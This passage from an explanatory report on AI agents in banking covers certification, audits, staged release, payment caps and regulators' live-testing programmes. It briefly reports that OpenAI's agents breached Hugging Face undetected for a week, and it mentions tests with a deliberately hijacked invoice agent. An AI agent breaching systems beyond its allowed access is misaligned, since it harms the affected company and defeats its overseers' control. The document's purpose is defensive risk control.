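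An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may show that a bank has a procedure for testing agents and follows it. It does not certify that the invoice agent blocks unapproved transfers or that the selection limit is 60%. The bank also defines the scope of its management system, so a customer has to check whether the certificate covers the department that runs the agent.

Audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, aim to go deeper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer. These levels make the auditor's access and the possibility of deception explicit, which the accountants' levels of limited and reasonable assurance do not. But even a thorough audit of a model developer would not cover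 the bank's payment rules, credentials or reviewers.

State legislators have also addressed AI audits in Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405. The 2025 version of the California bill would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment makes it easier to hold an auditor responsible for a bad report, but a customer would still have to judge whether the auditor ran the right tests.

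| Check | Main subject | Main strength | Main gap for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | The bank's own agent and controls | Full access and frequent repetition | Same employer as the builders |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation's management system | Outside auditors whom an accreditation body can check | No direct finding about a particular control |
| Frontier AI audit | The model developer's systems and safety practices | Access to information that customers lack | The bank's deployment |
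| Independent audit of the assurance case | A stated claim about one deployment | Tests the evidence the committee relies on | Depends on the auditor's skill, access and independence |

The last row comes closest to assurance as ISAE 3000 defines it. It also requires the most work from the auditor, who would have to repeat some attacks, examine the raw run data, check the proof's assumptions against the deployed software and speak to the reviewers.

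### Objections to assurance cases

People who have to write a safety case tend to look for evidence of safety. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and its safety case missed the dangers that led to the fire.

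Supporters of safety cases reply that someone should have the job of trying to prove the case wrong. Barrett and colleagues suggest questions for this, such as whether the team looked for evidence against its claim and whether supportive evidence has another explanation. This is reasonable if the challenger can delay a launch. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, so naming an outside adviser offers little protection by itself.

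Another objection is that a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who reports too many problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a remedy in Gujarat, India. The researchers assigned environmental auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories reduced their emissions.

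The experiment changed several conditions at once, so it does not show how much payment alone mattered. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI agent. Still, regulators could copy the arrangement. British financial regulators can already appoint a "skilled person" to review a bank at the bank's expense, which takes the choice of reviewer away from the bank.

Critics also fear that companies will collect certificates awarded for paperwork. The concern is justified when a buyer treats a management-system certificate as proof that a product is safe. Defenders can fairly answer that procedures matter, because a bank without version records or an incident process cannot keep any other evidence current. A buyer can reduce the risk by asking which claim the certificate supports, which version and deployment it covers, what the auditor tested directly, and which doubts remain open. If the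 auditor reviewed only documents, the certificate is evidence about the bank's procedures, and the buyer still needs evidence about the agent.

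## Can an agent be used before the evidence is complete?

Some evidence about an agent appears only after the agent starts work. Tests before launch cannot show how carefully employees will check invoices in the sixth month, or what fraudsters will try once they learn that software reads the invoices. A bank that refuses to launch the agent without this evidence has no way to collect it.

Companies raised this problem with the UK's FCA when it proposed a programme for testing AI in live markets. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses and does not set out the regulator's own views. Respondents reported that many prototypes with technical merit go no further, partly because firms are unsure what the rules require. They added that a model can behave very differently in use than in earlier tests, and that rare events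 with severe effects are hard to test for.

They also had no agreed way to decide when a system is ready. They didn't know whether 90% accuracy is enough or it has to be 95%, or whether the system should match the employees who do the work now or do much better. Most respondents were not regulated firms, and some sell AI or advice about it, which gives them an interest in faster deployment. But their complaint about thresholds is fair, since the supervisors' documents leave the bank to set them.

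### Wait, limit the agent, or rely on existing law

Tuan and Sanyal want strong assurance before launch. They object that monitoring a live agent helps only after it has done harm, and that human approval leaves verification to reviewers who may lack the expertise. Makers of aircraft, car and medical software already have to verify it before release. Tuan and Sanyal define four levels of autonomy: the agent recommends actions, proposes whole plans, acts within set boundaries, or acts without approval and reports afterwards. Each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. They present this as a design requirement and have not proved it.

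The paper's own example suggests that simulated tests are not enough. The Vietnamese bank's sanctions-screening agent missed its two matches in shadow mode, where it processed real cases but could not act on its answers. The simulated tests flagged the faulty name rule only afterwards. Running them earlier might have prevented the misses, but the real cases produced useful evidence while the agent's mistakes had no effect on decisions.

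A bank can launch an agent before the evidence is complete and limit its authority to what the evidence supports. The OCC comes closest to this position with its "graduated control model", but it ties controls to possible harm and does not say that authority should grow as evidence accumulates. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a use approved for internal research may need another review before it affects customers. The firm also advises companies to treat any expansion of an agent's access or autonomy as a formal change.

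The FCA (2026) prefers to rely on existing law, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's head, Nikhil Rathi, repeated this preference to a parliamentary committee in October 2026. The rationale is sensible, since a firm that is responsible for its customers' losses has a reason to restrain its agents and knows its own business better than the people who write the rules.

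Liability works less well when nobody knows who is liable. *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026), by the payments company GoCardless, describes the company's test of an agent with real customers. It concludes that current rules, which assume a person gives the instruction, are harder to apply when an agent does. In a survey of 2,184 UK adults for GoCardless (2026), 44% thought the agent's provider should correct a payment mistake, 22% thought the payer should be accountable, and 32% would not know who was responsible.

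Existing law can also delay careful firms without stopping careless ones. Some of the FCA's respondents said senior managers hesitate to approve AI because they may be held personally responsible and don't know which precautions count as "reasonable steps". Other firms launched AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them. When risks emerged, their staff had no clear way to raise concerns, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

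These positions overlap in practice. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA also wants "continuous, conditional assurance" for agents. The positions still differ, mostly on how much a firm must know before an agent first acts without approval. That depends on how much the firm could lose before somebody stops the agent.

### Why total exposure matters more than the average failure rate

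Suppose a US company lets its invoice agent pay up to $500 per invoice without approval, and the agent can make 2,000 payments before anyone detects a fault. If each payment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong and the failures are independent, the company can expect two wrong payments on average, and its expected loss is at most $1,000. The chance of losing more than $5,000 is below 1 in 100,000.

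But if one fault affects every payment, the company can lose 2,000 × $500, or $1 million. This could happen if an update made the agent read the wrong line of every invoice, or if a thief altered the supplier database. The FCA found a related weakness in firms that had built products around a single AI model and had no alternative.

These situations can have the same average failure rate. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 payments a day and each day carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that misdirects all of them. Each payment still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong. The expected daily loss is still at most $1,000, but on any one day the company loses either nothing or up to $1 million.

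This agent has about a 78% chance of completing a year of 250 working days without an error. The company would then have 500,000 correct payments on record. If it treated the payments as independent, it would conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate is below 6 in a million, although the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

The maximum loss does not depend on the failure rate:

maximum loss = limit per action × number of actions before the agent stops

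| Change | Expected loss before detection, if failures are independent | Loss if one fault affects every payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Failure rate falls to 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $1,000,000 |
| Limit per payment falls to $50 | $100 | $100,000 |
| Staff detect the fault after 200 payments | $100 | $100,000 |
| Agent stops after $20,000 until a person checks its payments | $20 | $20,000 |

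A cap on total payments reduces the worst possible loss from any cause, including unforeseen ones, while making the agent ten times more reliable does not. The cap has to count correct payments too, because the enforcement point cannot distinguish them from wrong ones. If each payment is $500, the agent therefore stops after 40 payments, even if all of them were correct.

The person who then checks the payments has to compare the account numbers with a reliable record. If the check is a formality, the agent will misdirect the next 40 payments too. The company also needs a cap across all its agents, since 50 agents with separate caps of $20,000 could still lose $1 million through a shared fault. The software must count payments still in progress toward the caps, or several simultaneous payments could each be approved and together exceed a cap.

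Detection can take much longer than planned. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face. At 2,000 payments a day and without a total cap, a delay of five working days would expose the company to a $5 million loss.

Dollar caps work for payments but not for every kind of harm. A $500 payment to a sanctioned company could lead to penalties far above $500, and a refund can't undo the leak of a customer file. For data, the company could cap the number of records an agent can read in a day. It should block any action for which even one failure would be unacceptable.

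### Staged release

A company can collect evidence from real work by increasing an agent's authority in stages. Each stage needs a list of the evidence required to enter it, a rule for stopping the agent immediately, and conditions for returning to the previous stage. No supervisor prescribes specific numbers, so those below are examples for the invoice agent.

| Stage | Entry evidence | Stopping rule | What triggers a return |
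|---|---|---|---|
| Observation without power to act | Acceptable error rate on old invoices; confirmation that the agent has no payment credentials | The agent changes anything, or sends data outside the company | More errors on live invoices than the preset limit; return to offline tests |
| Reversible actions with approval | 299 varied live invoices without a wrong proposal; a successful trial of reviewers; a successful cancellation drill | A payment leaves without approval, or a cancellation fails | Reviewers miss too many planted faults, or the language model changes |
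| Capped autonomous actions | 2,995 varied proposals without a wrong account; a deliberately hijacked agent fails to exceed the limits | The total reaches $20,000, one payment reaches a wrong account, or monitoring fails | A confirmed wrong payment, a successful attack, a new model or a new tool |
| Wider authority | A clean record under the lower cap; fresh tests on the new kinds of payment; an independent review of the assurance case | The agent reaches the new total cap or breaks any limit | A change that voids the evidence, or an unexplained rise in errors or blocked attempts |

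During observation, the agent reads live invoices and records what it would have paid, while employees pay the invoices as before. Someone then examines every difference, because the employee may have made the mistake. Observation shows how the agent handles real suppliers and formats, but not whether employees will rely on it too much. It is also a weak test of attacks on the agent, because fraudsters have little reason to target an agent that cannot pay them.

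In the approval stage, the company has to make payments reversible, for example by holding each one for 24 hours. It should count the agent's wrong proposals as well as wrong payments. Otherwise an alert reviewer could make an unreliable agent look accurate, and the company would discover the errors only after removing the reviewer.

At 40 invoices a day, collecting the 2,995 proposals needed as evidence for capped autonomy takes about 75 working days, or longer if many of the invoices are similar. If the company changed its language model every month, it would see only about 800 proposals per version and never reach the target.

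A tight cap on total payments can justify letting the agent start earlier. After 299 independent proposals without an error, the company can claim a failure rate below 1%. Even at a rate of 1%, 40 payments of $500 would lose $200 on average, and a fault affecting all 40 would lose at most $20,000. A company that can afford that loss might reasonably let the agent start on this evidence, but it could not justify a $1 million cap in the same way.

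An agent that handles small payments reliably may not handle large ones as well, so the company has to consider the difference before widening the agent's authority. Larger invoices may have different formats and more complicated terms, and they are more attractive to thieves. A fraudster who has found a weakness may wait for the limit to rise before exploiting it. The company should raise one limit at a time and run new tests at the higher amount.

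In Tuan and Sanyal's framework, an agent at the third level asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. Because an agent may be overconfident, the company also needs stopping rules based on facts the agent cannot change, such as the total amount paid. The company has to write these rules before launch and let the software apply them, since a manager whose project is at stake will be tempted to excuse the first failure.

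### What live trials have shown in the United Kingdom

The FCA's AI Live Testing programme lets selected firms use AI with real customers while they receive support from the regulator and Advai, an AI testing specialist. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025) explains that the programme is voluntary and competitive, and that applicants must already have a proof of concept. The first group included Santander. A second group of eight, including Barclays, Lloyds Banking Group and UBS, began testing in April 2026.

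GoCardless belonged to the second group. It built an agent that discusses a purchase or donation in a chat window and sets up a Direct Debit, a standing permission to collect money from the payer's bank account. The payer confirms the Direct Debit in a checkout inside the chat. In September 2026, the company used the agent to collect a recurring donation for Trussell, a charity that supports food banks, which it describes as the UK's first live payment of its kind. It added one-off payments in October.

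The agent fits the approval stage because a person confirms each arrangement and can cancel it later. GoCardless says the test confirmed its belief that payments between bank accounts suit agents best. But GoCardless sells such payments, and its write-up doesn't give the number of transactions, the error rate or any attack results. The test shows that the checkout works and that unpredictable conversations were hard to design for, but it provides no evidence about an agent that pays without confirmation.

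The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. It has already published examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. Some firms had relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them, and one had to redesign a product when its supplier retired the underlying model.

Many firms are deploying agents before the evaluation is complete. Legal 500 reports a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of 105 firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey covers only firms that responded, but this pattern of use suggests that most of their agents are still in the early stages of autonomy.

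The FCA also wants firms to report near-misses involving agents. When the enforcement point blocks a payment to a thief, no money is lost, but the incident still shows how the attack was attempted and which control stopped it. If firms shared these reports, a bank could learn from many deployments without suffering the losses itself. This would be most useful for rare failures, which a single bank may not see for years.

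### EU sandboxes are mostly still to come

The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies can develop and test AI, including under real conditions where appropriate. A participant that follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to other people, including customers.

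The Act also allows companies to test its listed high-risk uses, such as consumer credit decisions, outside a sandbox. A test can normally last up to six months and may be extended once for another six months. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A lender could use these rules for the observation and approval stages, but it could hardly use them for irreversible decisions.

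In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox in operation, with 12 high-risk systems, and sixteen countries had announced no plans for one, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for setting up sandboxes from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The law firm CMS describes plans for a further sandbox at EU level, to be run by the European Commission's AI Office from 2028. Depending on where it operates, a bank that wants to test an agent now may have to do so outside a sandbox.

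### Approving updates in advance

A company that returns to an earlier stage after every model update may never leave it. US medical regulators have addressed a similar problem with predetermined change control plans, in which the maker of an AI device describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews the plan with the original device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without applying for permission each time. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points out that other changes may still require a new application.

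The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. Before release, the developers also had to compare the new version with the old one in different patient groups, to check that an average improvement did not hide a decline in one group.

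These plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of 168 AI devices authorised by the FDA in 2024 had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

A bank could ask its risk committee to approve a similar plan for the invoice agent. The plan might allow a new version of the language model if it passes a fresh set of 299 invoices, repeats none of the old version's corrected errors and resists new attacks. For the first month, the total cap would fall from $20,000 to $5,000 to limit the damage if the tests missed something. The plan would not cover a new tool, a new country or a higher payment limit, so any of these would send the agent back to the approval stage.

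The medical approach depends on the maker controlling its own updates, so a bank that rents a language model would first need a contract that guarantees a fixed version and advance notice of any changes to the model. An update to a general-purpose model can also alter many behaviours at once, so it is much harder to describe in advance than a planned improvement to a diagnostic tool.
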